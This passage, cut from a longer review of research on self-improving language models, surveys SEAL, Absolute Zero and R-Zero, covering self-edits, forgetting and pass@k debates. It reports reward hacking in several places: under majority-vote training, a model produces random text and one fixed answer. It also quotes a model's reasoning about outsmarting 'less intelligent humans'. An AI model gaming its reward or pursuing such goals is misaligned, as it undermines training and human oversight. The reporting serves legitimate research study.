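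| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and self-edits from the untrained model | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and implications written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and self-edits after two rounds (SEAL) | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the passage alone barely helped, so the rewriting matters. The two rounds of training added a further 7.3 points in the single-passage setting. If the questions are independent, each score has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so this gain is probably real, but the 0.7-point lead over GPT-4.1's data could easily be due to chance.

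The 200-passage scores changed after the first version of the paper. SLT Creative's *Self-Adapting Language Models (SEAL)*, a company's summary of the work, lists 58.2% for SEAL and 59.4% with GPT-4.1's data, which reverses the earlier ranking. The popular claim that SEAL writes better training data than GPT-4.1 therefore has little support, though roughly matching a much stronger model is still a good result for a small one.

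The 7.3-point gain is also relevant to recursive improvement, because SEAL changes its own weights through self-edits. After training, the model gained more from each update, so in a narrow sense it became better at improving itself. The same model writes the self-edits and learns from them, so both roles changed together and the comparison is not quite a swap test. Having the original model learn from the self-edits written before and after training would have separated the two effects.

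The improvement doesn't feed back into itself, either. A self-edit about a lighthouse should help the model answer questions about the lighthouse. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (Cheong, Cong and colleagues, 2026) points out that the test does not measure whether a self-edit makes the model better at absorbing other passages. That skill comes from the outer loop, which people designed and which never changes.

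### A better prompt did as much as the training

Zweiger and colleagues noticed that training made the self-edits longer, so they tested whether a different prompt could achieve the same thing. These are the single-passage scores for five prompts:

| What the prompt asks for | Before training | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implications (used in the main results) | 39.7% | 43.7% | 47.0% |
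| A long list of implications | 49.3% | 52.4% | 51.8% |
| A very long list of implications | 45.0% | 51.5% | 52.1% |
| The passage rewritten in a few different ways | 49.4% | 55.3% | 55.6% |
| Questions and answers | 37.3% | 42.8% | 48.7% |

Adding the word "long" to the prompt raised the score by 9.6 points, more than both rounds of training combined. Training still helped with every prompt, but two rounds added only 2.5 points for the long list. That is below the range of roughly 6 to 11 points that Zweiger and colleagues give for all the prompts. Gains also shrank quickly. With the rewriting prompt, the first round added 5.9 points and the second 0.3, and the researchers report diminishing gains from further rounds with the original prompt.

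If the prompt matters this much, the model might do better by writing its own. Cheong and colleagues had Qwen3-8B write the prompt for generating training data and choose the fine-tuning settings, such as the learning rate. In one version, the model also saw an archive of the two best and two worst prompts so far. The researchers started this archive with prompts from the SEAL experiments. In every version, the model trained only on the self-edits, not on the original passage.

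| Source of the instruction | Before training | After 2 rounds | After 4 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: list implications | 20.3% | 23.9% | 27.4% |
| People: rewrite the passage | 50.3% | 45.6% | 40.7% |
| The model, without an archive | 26.3% | 27.9% | 28.7% |
| The model, with an archive | 4.4% | 45.1% | 36.5% |

The best human-written instruction outperformed the model's throughout. Without an archive, the model ended up turning passages into metaphors and if-then statements, which did little for factual questions. With an archive, it did badly at first because it set the learning rate too high, then recovered by combining paraphrases with implications. Those were the top two human-written instructions in its archive, and none of the model's own displaced them. By the last round, its five proposals had identical settings and nearly identical wording.

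The rewriting instruction is the more worrying case for SEAL, since scores fell almost ten points over four rounds of the kind of training that had raised them in the original experiment. Cheong and colleagues used a newer model that had already been through reinforcement learning, kept two winners per passage instead of one, and left out the passage, so it is hard to know which change was responsible. They also found that the rewrites got shorter, and suspect that the training favored short, safe versions that omitted facts.

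### More self-edits run into repetition

In *SPA*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept the same 200-passage setting, model and questions but varied the amount of training data. SEAL's score rose from 58.2% with five self-edits per passage to 70.7% with 27 self-edits. It then levelled off, reaching only 74.2% with 120 million tokens of text, about 4,000 times the length of the original passages.

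Without any reinforcement learning, the same model reached 91.3% with the same amount of text when it used seven human-written prompts for such things as a mind map, a case study and a discussion between two readers. This almost matched the 91.4% it scores when given the passages. SEAL was slightly ahead only when there was very little data.

The likely cause is repetition. On a sample of five passages, a compression program shrank SEAL's text by a factor of 19 and the text from the seven prompts by a factor of 4.4. SEAL's reward scores each self-edit separately, so training doesn't favor a second one that covers what the first left out. Even a single fixed prompt asking for implications, worded slightly differently from SEAL's, reached 85.5% with less than a fifth of the text. At this scale, training the model to write self-edits seems to have made them less useful.

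### Choosing settings for ARC puzzles

Zweiger and colleagues also tried a different kind of self-edit on ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few example grids and applies it to a new grid. The model fills in a short form instead of writing training text. On the form, it chooses which ready-made tools will create extra examples, for instance by rotating or resizing the grids, and sets the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and which parts of the text to learn from. The program fine-tunes a copy of the model with those settings and checks whether the copy solves the puzzle.

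The model was Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small one. It trained for one round on 11 puzzles, with 15 self-edits for each, and then wrote five self-edits for each of eight held-out puzzles. Of these 40 self-edits, 29 (72.5%) led to a correct solution, compared with 20% before training. The model solved none of the puzzles from the examples alone and all of them with a human-designed configuration.

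The improvement is large, but the test is small and selective. The 40 attempts cover only eight puzzles, and the researchers picked puzzles that the model could solve with good settings, which helps explain the 100% for the human configuration. That configuration was the same for every puzzle, so a model could do well by finding one decent group of settings and repeating it, without adapting to each puzzle.

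### What people supplied

The set of tools came from earlier human work, some of it by SEAL researchers. In the SQuAD experiment, people wrote the passages, questions and reference answers, chose the prompt and searched for good fine-tuning settings. The self-edits are new text, but their facts come from the human-written passages.

The questions matter most because they produce the reward. After training, the model can write a self-edit for a passage that has no questions, but nothing can detect a harmful one. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own questions while the passage is still in its context, but a model that misreads the passage could write a wrong answer key and then be rewarded for learning it. Absolute Zero, the subject of the next section, also trains on problems that the model sets itself, but a code interpreter checks the answers.

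### Later edits damage earlier ones

In the single-passage experiments, every update starts from the same model, but an agent that keeps learning would have to apply each self-edit on top of the last. Zweiger and colleagues tried this with eight passages in a row and retested the model on the earlier ones after each update. Accuracy on those passages gradually fell, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. The model did not collapse completely, and the researchers had not trained it to avoid forgetting.

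A longer sequence was much worse. Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consolidating Language Models*, applied SEAL's procedure to 100 passages in a row. They compared it with their own system, SCoL, in which the model chooses up to ten of its 28 layers for each update. SCoL's reward includes a penalty for forgetting:

r = accuracy on the new passage − λ · average drop on earlier passages.

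| Method | Accuracy right after each update | Accuracy on earlier passages at the end |
|---|---|---|
| No updates | 28.2% | 28.2% |
| SEAL's procedure | 13.7% | 1.3% |
| SCoL without the penalty (λ = 0) | 34.3% | 14.6% |
| SCoL (λ = 1) | 35.4% | 20.5% |
| Always updating the last ten layers | 28.8% | 20.1% |

SEAL's procedure also hurt the model's performance on new passages. On average, the model answered only 13.7% of the questions about a passage it had just studied, half as many as a model that had never seen it. SCoL avoided most of this damage, but always updating the last ten layers preserved almost as much earlier knowledge, so the model's own choices mainly helped it learn new passages. Even with SCoL, the model ended up scoring lower on the earlier passages than the 28.2% it would have scored without any updates.

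The content of later updates may matter more than how well the model first learned a fact. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught a small model 20 invented facts one at a time, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. When the training repeated a single statement of each fact, the model ended up answering 1% of questions about the earlier facts correctly. With 24 varied examples per fact, it answered 46% correctly.

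They then tested varied training examples separately for one original fact and for ten later ones. Varied examples for the later facts raised retention of the original by about 38 points, while varied examples for the original made no clear difference. This suggests that the repetitive text Tang and colleagues found in SEAL could also make forgetting worse, although O'Neill and colleagues did not test SEAL. They also found that forgotten facts leave traces. Among facts for which the model now failed every question, the typical fact's statement had kept 69% of the likelihood it gained from training.

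*In-Cell Learning* (2026) describes a method that keeps changes to the weights within fixed bounds, which puts a hard limit on how much the model can learn over its lifetime. In a run of four updates, the model kept 31% of its recall on the first task, and each update left about 82.5% of the previous room for new learning. At that rate, 90% of the model's lifetime capacity would be gone within twelve updates. SEAL's updates have no such bounds, so these figures do not apply to it directly.

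### The cost of a loop that never stops

Each reward in SEAL takes 30 to 45 seconds to compute, because the program has to fine-tune a model and then test it. A script that compares an answer with an answer key takes a tiny fraction of that time. Guarding against forgetting requires more computation, since the program must keep retesting old material. SCoL tries ten candidate updates for each passage during training and checks every candidate on all the earlier passages. That means 12,250 retests for 50 passages, and doubling the number of passages would roughly quadruple the retests. A loop meant to run indefinitely would have to test only a sample of what it had learned, so it would miss some of what it had forgotten.

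According to VentureBeat, Pari advises companies to be selective about what goes into the weights permanently and to keep facts that change in an external memory. This is sensible, but it means giving up on the idea of a model that absorbs everything it reads. Pari also told VentureBeat that larger models write more useful self-edits, and that the team had not yet tested whether the skill carries over to entirely new domains.

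In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (November 2026), Fan, He and colleagues had Qwen3.5, a 27-billion-parameter model, write code to change its own weights without fine-tuning. The model could run itself on practice problems with and without an edit, then submit the edit or withdraw it. In its best session, accuracy on 490 held-out mathematics problems rose from 57.2% to 63.8%. One of the main faults it reduced was running out of space before answering, as when the original model repeated the same sentence 549 times on one problem.

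The three smaller models in the same family failed to improve themselves, and the 9-billion-parameter one submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. The large model withdrew its edits in five of its first eight sessions, which may be as important as the edits it kept. Fan and colleagues' chart shows accuracy rising over the eight sessions, but each session started from the original weights, and the unedited model did all the editing. The chart therefore plots the accuracy of the latest submitted edit from a series of separate attempts. The sessions don't test whether edits can build on one another, or whether an edited model would be better at making the next edit.

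## Absolute Zero, a model that sets itself checkable problems

The Absolute Zero Reasoner sets itself problems about small computer programs, whereas SEAL needs questions that people wrote. One language model writes and solves the problems, and a Python interpreter finds the right answers by running the code. Researchers at Tsinghua University and two other institutions released it in May 2025. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model got better at both coding and mathematics, although the only example people gave it was a function that returns its input unchanged.

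### Three problems from one program

Each problem starts with a program, an input and the output the program returns. The kind of problem depends on which of the three is hidden. For example, the program might return the second-largest distinct number in a list, so the input [3, 9, 4, 9] gives 4.

- **Predict the output.** The solver sees the program and the list, and must answer 4.
- **Find an input.** The solver sees the program and the output 4, and must supply a list that produces it. [4, 5] is as good as the original list, because the interpreter checks only that the program returns 4.
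- **Infer the program.** The solver sees a short description and half of a set of input-output pairs, and writes a program that must also work on the hidden half. If the visible lists have no repeated numbers, the solver might just sort the list and take the second number from the end. On [3, 9, 4, 9] that program returns 9, so a hidden pair would expose the mistake.

The same model acts as proposer and solver. In each round, the proposer receives a few earlier problems and a prompt asking for something different. It usually writes a new program and an input. For the third kind of problem, it takes a program from an earlier round and writes new inputs and a description. The system then runs the code to get the outputs. It rejects programs that crash, use packages that could damage the computer, or give different results when run twice. Valid problems go into a buffer that supplies the examples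 for later prompts. The solver then attempts a batch of problems, and a single weight update trains the model in both roles.

### The proposer's reward

The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on how often the solver succeeds. The solver tries each problem n times, and if it gets a share s of the attempts right, the proposer earns

r = 1 − s if 0 < s < 1, and r = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1.

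The solver learns little from problems it always gets right, while those it never gets right give training no successful attempt to reinforce and may be impossible for it to solve. If the proposer got the full reward of 1 for problems the solver never gets right, it could get that reward every time by asking for the output of a scrambling function, which no model can work out without running the code.

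The formula appears to favor the hardest problems that the solver can manage at all, yet Zhao and colleagues say they are aiming for moderate difficulty. Both are true, because a very hard problem will usually show no successes in a handful of attempts. If the solver's true chance of success is p, the proposer can expect to earn

E[r] = 1 − p − (1 − p)^n.

With eight attempts per problem, for example, this gives:

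| True chance of success | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 5% | 0.29 |
| 26% | 0.65 (the maximum) |
| 50% | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.10 |
| 100% | 0 |

The exact shape of the reward may not matter much. In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) tried a reward that is highest when the solver gets half its attempts right, and final accuracy fell by 2%.

As the solver improves, problems that once earned the proposer high rewards become too easy, so the proposer has to write harder ones. Chae and colleagues checked this with 800 output-prediction problems from different stages of training and found that the later ones were harder.

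Learning to set better practice problems is the part of Absolute Zero closest to recursive improvement, but the evidence that it helps is weak. The full system's average score was 46.8%. When the researchers trained the model only to solve problems and prompted it to write them, the score was 45.4%, a gap small enough to be chance. Showing the model earlier problems when it wrote new ones made a larger difference, since the score without them was 43.8%.

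### Gains by model size

Zhao and colleagues tested the models on three coding benchmarks and six mathematics benchmarks. The overall score is the average of the coding average and the mathematics average.

| Starting model | Coding | Mathematics | Overall | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3B | 51.2% → 54.9% | 18.8% → 26.5% | 35.0% → 40.7% | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7B | 56.6% → 61.6% | 23.9% → 39.1% | 40.2% → 50.4% | 10.2 |
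| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14B | 60.0% → 63.6% | 20.2% → 43.0% | 40.1% → 53.3% | 13.2 |
| Llama-3.1, 8B | 28.5% → 31.6% | 3.4% → 6.8% | 16.0% → 19.2% | 3.2 |

Larger Qwen models gained more overall, but only because their mathematics scores rose more. The coding gains were between 3.6 and 5.0 points and did not increase with model size. The 14B model started with a lower mathematics score than the 7B one, which suggests it could already do more mathematics than its score showed.

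Absolute Zero raised the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B from 39.8% to 46.8%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the version its developers trained to follow instructions, scores 46.7% on the same benchmarks. Much of the gain may therefore consist of habits that ordinary training also gives a raw model, such as working step by step and finishing with a clear answer. It is still impressive that the model could learn these habits from problems about code that it wrote itself.

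### The comparison with human-curated problems

The headline result is that the 7B coding model, at 50.4%, beat the best earlier model of its kind by 1.8 points, although that model had trained on 57,000 problems that people had curated. However, the two started from different versions of Qwen. The comparison looks different with the starting model held fixed:

| Starting model | Training | Curated problems | Coding | Mathematics | Overall |
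|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Open-Reasoner-Zero | 57,000 | 55.6% | 41.6% | 48.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Absolute Zero | 0 | 55.2% | 38.4% | 46.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SimpleRL-Zoo | 8,500 | 54.0% | 38.5% | 46.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | Absolute Zero | 0 | 61.6% | 39.1% | 50.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | AceCoder (rule-based reward) | 22,000 | 60.0% | 28.5% | 44.3% |

Absolute Zero scored 1.8 points lower than training on the 57,000 curated problems when both started from the general-purpose model. When both started from the coding model, Absolute Zero scored six points higher than AceCoder, with almost all of the difference in mathematics, which AceCoder had not been trained on. Self-made problems were therefore competitive with curated ones, but the results don't show that they are better.

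The transfer from code to mathematics is more surprising. Models trained on curated coding problems gained an average of only 0.65 points in mathematics, while the two 7B Absolute Zero models gained 10.9 and 15.2. Tracing a program by hand may be better practice for mathematics than writing one. The variety of problems seems to matter too, since removing those in which the model had to infer a program lowered the mathematics score by about five points.

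### What people supplied

"Zero data" in the paper's title means no outside training problems. The model's pretraining still relied on human text, with especially large amounts of code for the coding version of Qwen. People also chose Python, the three problem formats, the prompts, the reward formula and the rules for rejecting programs. The Python interpreter matters most because it provides a check from outside the model. But it can't determine whether a problem is worth practising, and most subjects have no equivalent. R-Zero, covered in the next section, uses a vote among the model's own answers instead.

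The interpreter also doesn't check the reasoning behind an answer. During the Llama run, the model sometimes produced reasoning that worried the researchers. In one case it wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues call this an "uh-oh moment" and conclude that such systems still need human oversight.

One odd passage from a small model is poor evidence of a hidden goal, since the model's pretraining text contains plenty of science fiction. The researchers give examples of such passages but not how often they occur, so it is unclear whether the training made them more common. But the reward did not discourage them, because a correct answer earns the same reward whatever reasoning comes before it.

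### Reliability and reach

These benchmark scores are based on one answer per problem, so the gains may come from problems the model could already solve sometimes. Comparing pass@k at large k before and after training can test this.

Suppose model A has a 5% chance of solving each of 100 problems on any attempt. Model B has an 80% chance on 60 of them and never solves the other 40. Their pass@k scores are

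A: 1 − 0.95^k  B: 0.6 · (1 − 0.2^k).

| Attempts per problem (k) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 48% |
| 10 | 40% | 60% |
| 18 | 60% | 60% |
| 100 | 99% | 60% |

B is far more useful to someone who wants one answer, but A can solve more problems if something can pick out its correct attempts. If training turned A into B, the score would rise by 43 points, but the model would stop producing any correct attempts at 40 problems. A loop meant to keep improving would then have no correct attempts at those problems to learn from.

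In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in models trained on curated problems with checkable answers. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models (the same models before this training) solved more when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32B base model scored about nine points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts. Andrew Zhao, first author of the Absolute Zero paper, also co-wrote this paper.

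With so many attempts, a model may reach the right number through wrong reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an attempt only if the reasoning is correct too, and finds that training then helps at every k. But lucky guesses probably don't explain the whole pattern. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest school-level problems that the models had solved, and the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 out of 25. They found the same pattern in coding, where passing a full set of tests by luck is hard.

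Chae and colleagues ran this test on Absolute Zero, using the 3B and 7B coding models. The self-play models scored higher than their base models at small k but lower at large k. The drop at large k was not statistically significant, so the range of problems the models could solve may have stayed the same or shrunk slightly. The test gave no sign that it had grown. On this evidence, Absolute Zero made existing abilities more reliable. Chae and colleagues did not test the 14B model, which had gained the most.

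### The invisible leash

Chae and colleagues also argue that Absolute Zero can't go beyond its base model even in principle. They take the argument from Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*. In this kind of training, the model learns only from answers that it has produced itself. One step changes the probability π of giving answer y to problem x as follows:

π_new(y | x) = π_old(y | x) · w(y, x) / Z(x).

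Here w is larger for answers that earned more reward, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If π_old is zero, π_new is also zero, however large w is. So an answer the base model could never give remains impossible after any number of steps.

The proof is valid, but its first assumption fails for ordinary language models. These models give every possible text some probability, however small, so no correct answer starts with zero probability. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this in the current version of their paper, whose title now says that training "may or may not" escape its origin.

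Chae and colleagues also give a version for answers that are merely very unlikely, which limits how much the total probability of such answers can grow in one step. This growth can compound, so if each step could multiply the probability by at most 1.1, 200 steps could multiply it by up to 190 million.

The formula also treats every problem separately, but in a real network all problems share the same weights, so practice on one can change the model's answers to others it has never attempted. Absolute Zero, for example, practised only on code and improved at mathematics.

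The formula also can't explain why trained models stop solving some problems they could solve before. Wu and colleagues prove that, in the ideal case, training raises the probability of every correct answer to a problem by the same factor, so pass@k could never fall at any k. The losses must come from something the formula leaves out, such as interference between problems or the limited number of answers the model samples during training.

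How far training extends a model's reach is therefore a question for experiments. Wu and colleagues compared several trained models with their base models on thousands of questions, mostly with between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts at each:

| Trained model | Both solved | Only the trained model | Only the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
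| Nemotron-1-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |

Nvidia's ProRL is a method for unusually long training runs. Its developers, several of whom also worked on this comparison, had presented it as a way to enable a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before. The ProRL model solved 48 questions that its base model missed, but it missed almost four times as many that the base model solved. The losses were smaller in the 14B models, where the difference between 16 and 23 could easily be chance.

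Whether an ability counts as new depends on how many attempts the base model gets. In one set of puzzles, the solver has to color a network of 20 points so that no two connected points share a color. On the first attempt, an earlier ProRL model solved 88% of these and its base model solved none, but the base model solved 90% when given 4,096 attempts per puzzle. Training made the model dependable at a task the base model could already do, but too rarely to be of much practical use.

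### Training that went beyond the base model

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) give the clearest case of a model learning to solve problems that its base model could not, in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They invented a small programming language based on *Manufactoria*, a 2010 browser game about sorting robots by the colored tape they carry. In one family of puzzles, the program must accept every tape that contains a given sequence of colors. The 4B base model solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each. If the attempts were independent, its average chance of success per attempt was probably below 0.025%.

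Ordinary training with all-or-nothing rewards failed because there were no successes to reinforce. Sun and colleagues therefore began with partial credit for the share of test cases that a program passed. The model began to succeed very occasionally, and they then switched to all-or-nothing rewards. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of attempts succeeded, and then the success rate jumped. The final model solved all the test puzzles.

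A jump from 0% at 128 attempts to 100% is very different from the pattern Yue and colleagues describe, although the base model might have solved some of the problems with many thousands of attempts. The training method failed on a harder family of puzzles, where partial credit never led to a full solution. In another experiment, with programs that simulate bouncing balls, the trained model could combine skills it had practised separately, but it solved almost none of the problems that needed a different kind of solution.

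Easier problems can also help a model learn to solve harder ones. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) describes a path-finding task that the base model couldn't solve. When the researchers mixed in easier versions, the model learned those and then began to solve the hard one. But the easier problems have to be the right kind. Sun and colleagues found that practice on recognizing color patterns prepared the model for the tape puzzles, while equally difficult practice on treating the colors as binary numbers did not.

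Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) got larger gains on standard mathematics benchmarks in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. In each of three rounds, they found problems at the edge of what a model could solve, trained it on about 20 worked solutions from a teacher, and then used reinforcement learning. Across five models, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points, whereas it fell by 0.5 points with ordinary training. The trained models solved 226 of the 538 problems that the base models had failed, but failed 38 that the base models had solved.

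The teacher supplied outside help that Absolute Zero doesn't have. The base models' scores also look suspiciously low. An 8B DeepSeek model solved none of the AIME 2024 competition problems on the first attempt and only 17% within 256 attempts. In Wu and colleagues' tests, a much smaller DeepSeek model averaged 31% on the same problems with one attempt. The test settings may have lowered the base models' scores, for instance by cutting off long answers. In that case, some of the apparent new ability came from learning to work within those settings.

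Changing the training objective may help even without a teacher. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a method that, in most tests, kept the trained model ahead of its base model even at very large k, the number of attempts allowed per problem. In one comparison, the model trained this way solved three problems that neither the base model nor a conventionally trained one had solved.

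Newer evidence also supports the sceptical view, but it is limited. *What Broke & Why* (2026) states flatly that reinforcement learning "does not expand" what a model can do. In its experiment with Qwen3-14B, pass@1 rose by 2.1 points while pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. Those percentages match 20 and 19 problems out of 30, so the fall may amount to a single problem.

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) show in *Select and Improve* that training can help a great deal without producing a new method. They taught copies of a small model to solve arithmetic puzzles by working forwards from the start, backwards from the end, or either way at random. All three solved about 80% of short puzzles. After reinforcement learning on longer ones, the forwards-only model levelled off near 60% and the backwards-only model near 50%. The model that knew both methods passed 95% because it learned which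 one suited each puzzle, but none of the models invented a method it had not already seen.

Absolute Zero gets its methods from pretraining, and its proposer can supply easier problems that lead up to harder ones. But its rewards are all-or-nothing, so the solver gets no credit for getting closer to an answer, and the proposer gets none for a problem the solver can't yet solve. The infer-the-program problems would allow the kind of partial credit that worked for Sun and colleagues, because the interpreter already checks each hidden input-output pair separately.

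## R-Zero, a model that learns from its own majority vote

Absolute Zero can train only on problems that a Python interpreter can check. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which researchers at Tencent and three universities released in August 2025, works without any outside check. One copy of a language model, the challenger, writes mathematics questions in ordinary words. Another copy, the solver, answers each question ten times, and the most common answer counts as correct.

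### One round

The two copies start out identical, but each has its own weights from then on. A round begins with five updates to the challenger while the solver stays frozen. The challenger's prompt asks for a new competition-style problem that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve. For each question, it earns

r = 1 − 2 · |p − 0.5|,

where p is the share of the solver's ten answers that match the most common one. If seven answers agree, p is 0.7 and the reward is 1 − 2 · 0.2 = 0.6. The reward is 1 when five agree and 0 when all ten do. A question loses points if many others in the same batch have similar wording, and a badly formatted one earns nothing.

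The challenger then writes 8,000 questions, and the solver answers each one ten times. The program keeps a question only if three to seven of the answers agree. More agreement suggests the question is too easy, and less suggests it is ambiguous or the vote is unreliable. Finally, the solver trains on the remaining questions for 15 updates, with a reward of 1 for an answer that matches the most common of the original ten and 0 for any other.

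The formula measures agreement, not correctness. An ambiguous question might split the answers five to five, which earns the challenger full reward and gets the question past the filter. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) argues more generally that a sufficiently capable challenger can hit its target success rate with problems that teach the solver nothing useful.

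### Gains by model and by round

Huang and colleagues tested four models on seven mathematics benchmarks and three general reasoning benchmarks. These are the average scores before training and after three rounds, with a control in which the challenger received no training:

| Starting model | Mathematics | Mathematics, untrained challenger | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 42.6% → 49.9% | 45.0% | 26.3% → 31.1% |
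| Qwen3-8B | 48.6% → 53.7% | 52.1% | 32.0% → 34.5% |
| OctoThinker-3B | 26.6% → 29.3% | 27.5% | 7.5% → 11.1% |
| OctoThinker-8B | 36.4% → 38.5% | 37.0% | 11.7% → 23.0% |

Every model improved. Training the challenger added 4.9 points in mathematics for Qwen3-4B but only 1.6 for Qwen3-8B, which had already gained 3.5 points from an untrained challenger's questions. Chae and colleagues found that R-Zero's reward formula did not help Absolute Zero, and suggest that R-Zero's gains come from other parts of the system.

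The general reasoning gains are less certain. The paper lists the untrained Qwen3-4B's score on one of the three benchmarks, MMLU-Pro, as 50.6% in one table and 37.4% in another. The average gain was about five points if the first score is right, or about nine if the second is.

Most of the improvement in mathematics came in the first round. (The paper gives slightly different averages for some models here.)

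| Model | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 16.8% | 27.4% | 27.2% | 25.1% | 25.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 32.7% | 39.2% | 39.2% | 37.0% | 38.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.6% | 48.1% | 48.4% | 49.1% | 46.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.6% | 52.4% | 53.2% | 53.6% | – |

Larger models kept improving for longer, but all three models that went through a fourth round ended below their peak. Still, Qwen3-4B's peak with R-Zero alone was about the same as the 49.0% it reached when trained directly on human-labelled mathematics problems.

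Huang and colleagues also tested Qwen3-4B with parts of the system removed. Without the penalty for repetition, the mathematics score fell from 49.1% to 45.8%. Without the filter, it fell to 47.4%, and general reasoning fell to 26.7%, almost back to its starting score. When one model played both roles, as in Absolute Zero, its mathematics score peaked after the first round and dropped to 43.9% by the fourth. The labels it chose by majority vote were also less accurate from the start, perhaps because a model is overconfident about questions it wrote itself.

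The repetition penalty compares only the wording of questions within one batch. *R-Diverse* (2026) argues that a challenger can therefore return to old questions in later rounds, or keep testing the same reasoning skill in new words.

### Harder questions, worse labels

Huang and colleagues measured how often the vote was right on 200 questions from each of the first three rounds, treating GPT-4o's answers as the truth. The voted labels were 79% accurate in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. The questions had become harder, as intended. The solver from the end of round one answered 59% of the first round's questions correctly but only 47% of the third's.

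The labels produced by voting were still more accurate than the solver's single answers. No version of the solver got more than 61% of the first set or 51% of the third set right with a single answer. Training on the labels can improve a model for as long as that advantage lasts. But the labels may be less accurate than these figures suggest. In a separate check with Gemini as the judge, their accuracy fell from 71% to 49% over three rounds, and to 42% in the fourth.

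Wrong labels are probably not the only cause of the decline. The 0.6B model began to get worse when about 70% of its labels were correct, while the 4B model was still improving at 49%. Huang and colleagues suspect that training only on self-written material also reduces the variety of a model's output.

### How a vote reinforces a shared mistake

Suppose a question asks how many posts a 60-metre fence needs if there is one every five metres. The answer is 13, but in 60% of its attempts the solver leaves out the post at the end and says 12. The vote will usually pick 12. If each update raises the odds of the winning answer by half, ten updates that favour 12 will raise its share of attempts from 60% to 99%. With an answer key, ten updates of the same size would instead raise the share of attempts that give 13 from 40% to 97%.

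Voting cancels out only mistakes that differ from one attempt to the next. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, in an idealized case, the probability of the model's most likely answer approaches 1 whether or not that answer is correct. A model therefore gains from voting when its most common answers are mostly right.

An even easier way to earn the reward is to give the same answer to every question. The attempts then always agree, so the model gets the full reward regardless of the problem.

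### When training on consensus collapses

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) showed that this happens in practice. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same problems with two kinds of reward, one based on the true answers and one on the majority answer from 32 attempts. People supplied the problems, so the experiment isolates the effect of the vote.

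On two of the three training sets, voting matched the best results from true answers and roughly doubled the model's accuracy on held-out competition problems. On the third, a harder set of about 17,000 problems called DAPO, accuracy rose at a similar rate with both methods at first. With votes, it then peaked after 400 to 600 updates and collapsed, while with true answers it kept rising. As accuracy fell, the model's reward from the vote rose sharply. Its responses had turned into nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question.

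This is reward hacking, and it may leave many of the model's abilities intact. *Co-rewarding* (2025) found that models whose math training collapsed under majority voting still scored about as well as before on coding and general knowledge. The models seem to have learned a trick for filling in the final answer.

The size of the training set affects whether accuracy collapses. When Shafayat and colleagues trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, accuracy levelled off without collapsing. They think the model soon settled on one answer to each problem and had no more reward to gain, whereas a steady supply of new problems favors giving the same answer to all of them. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) likewise reports that collapse gets worse as the training set grows.

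The starting model matters too. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared several rewards based on a model's agreement with itself or its confidence. Performance rose and then fell with all of them, and when it fell depended more on the starting model than on the training settings. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026), majority voting gave lasting gains only to models with extra mathematical pretraining. A general-purpose 3B model improved on science questions at first but collapsed after 500 updates.

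Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies:

- **Stopping early.** A labelled sample of 1% of the DAPO problems was enough to find the peak. This preserves the gain but ends the improvement, and it requires some true answers.
- **Fixing the labels in advance.** Votes by the original model kept training stable and worked about as well as votes by the changing model. But a better solver then never produces better labels, so the loop loses its recursive part.
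- **Using easier problems.** Training on the easiest third of DAPO delayed the collapse and gave results comparable to training on the whole set with true answers. R-Zero does the opposite, because its challenger earns more for problems that divide the solver.

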